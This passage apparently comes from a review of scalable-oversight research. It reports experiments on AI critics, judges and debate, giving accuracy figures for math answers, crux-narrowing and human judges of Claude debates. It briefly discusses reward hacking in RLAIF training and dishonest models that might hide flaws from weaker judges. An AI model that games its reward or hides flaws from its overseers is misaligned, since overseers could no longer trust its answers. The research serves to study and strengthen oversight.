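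The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the three successful pairs, judges did their own checking in at least 78% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, that share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, because the judge summarized the objection instead of testing it. So a checkable step helps little if the referee doesn't check it. The experiment can't show how much checkability itself matters, because the two kinds of task used different models and the puzzles were much harder.

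Mathematics provides some evidence about solutions that are hard to check. In *VeRA* (2026), AI debaters assessed 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. Of the answers accepted, 55.1% were right with a single AI judge and 92.5% with debate. But debate still rejected about 21 right answers per run, partly because the hardest solutions were difficult to check. It also used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, which may explain some of the improvement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a smaller gain from training. Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with an AI judge alone and training with the true answers, but the judge ruled only on the final answer, not on the steps.

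Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method that narrows a disagreement to its crux, the premise or inference on which it depends. On difficult questions from several fields, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with standard debate. The narrowing may not account for the whole gain, because the method also let models adopt each other's answers, while standard debate required them to keep defending their own. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly, and say that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for both methods. Their result is therefore weak evidence about flaws that someone is trying to hide.

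Debate can also help when judges have no way to execute or formally check a step. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an experiment in which people read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing from only one side produced no improvement. The final accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, and the debaters were told to defend assigned positions but were not trained to deceive. Results for AI judges on the same kind of question were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.
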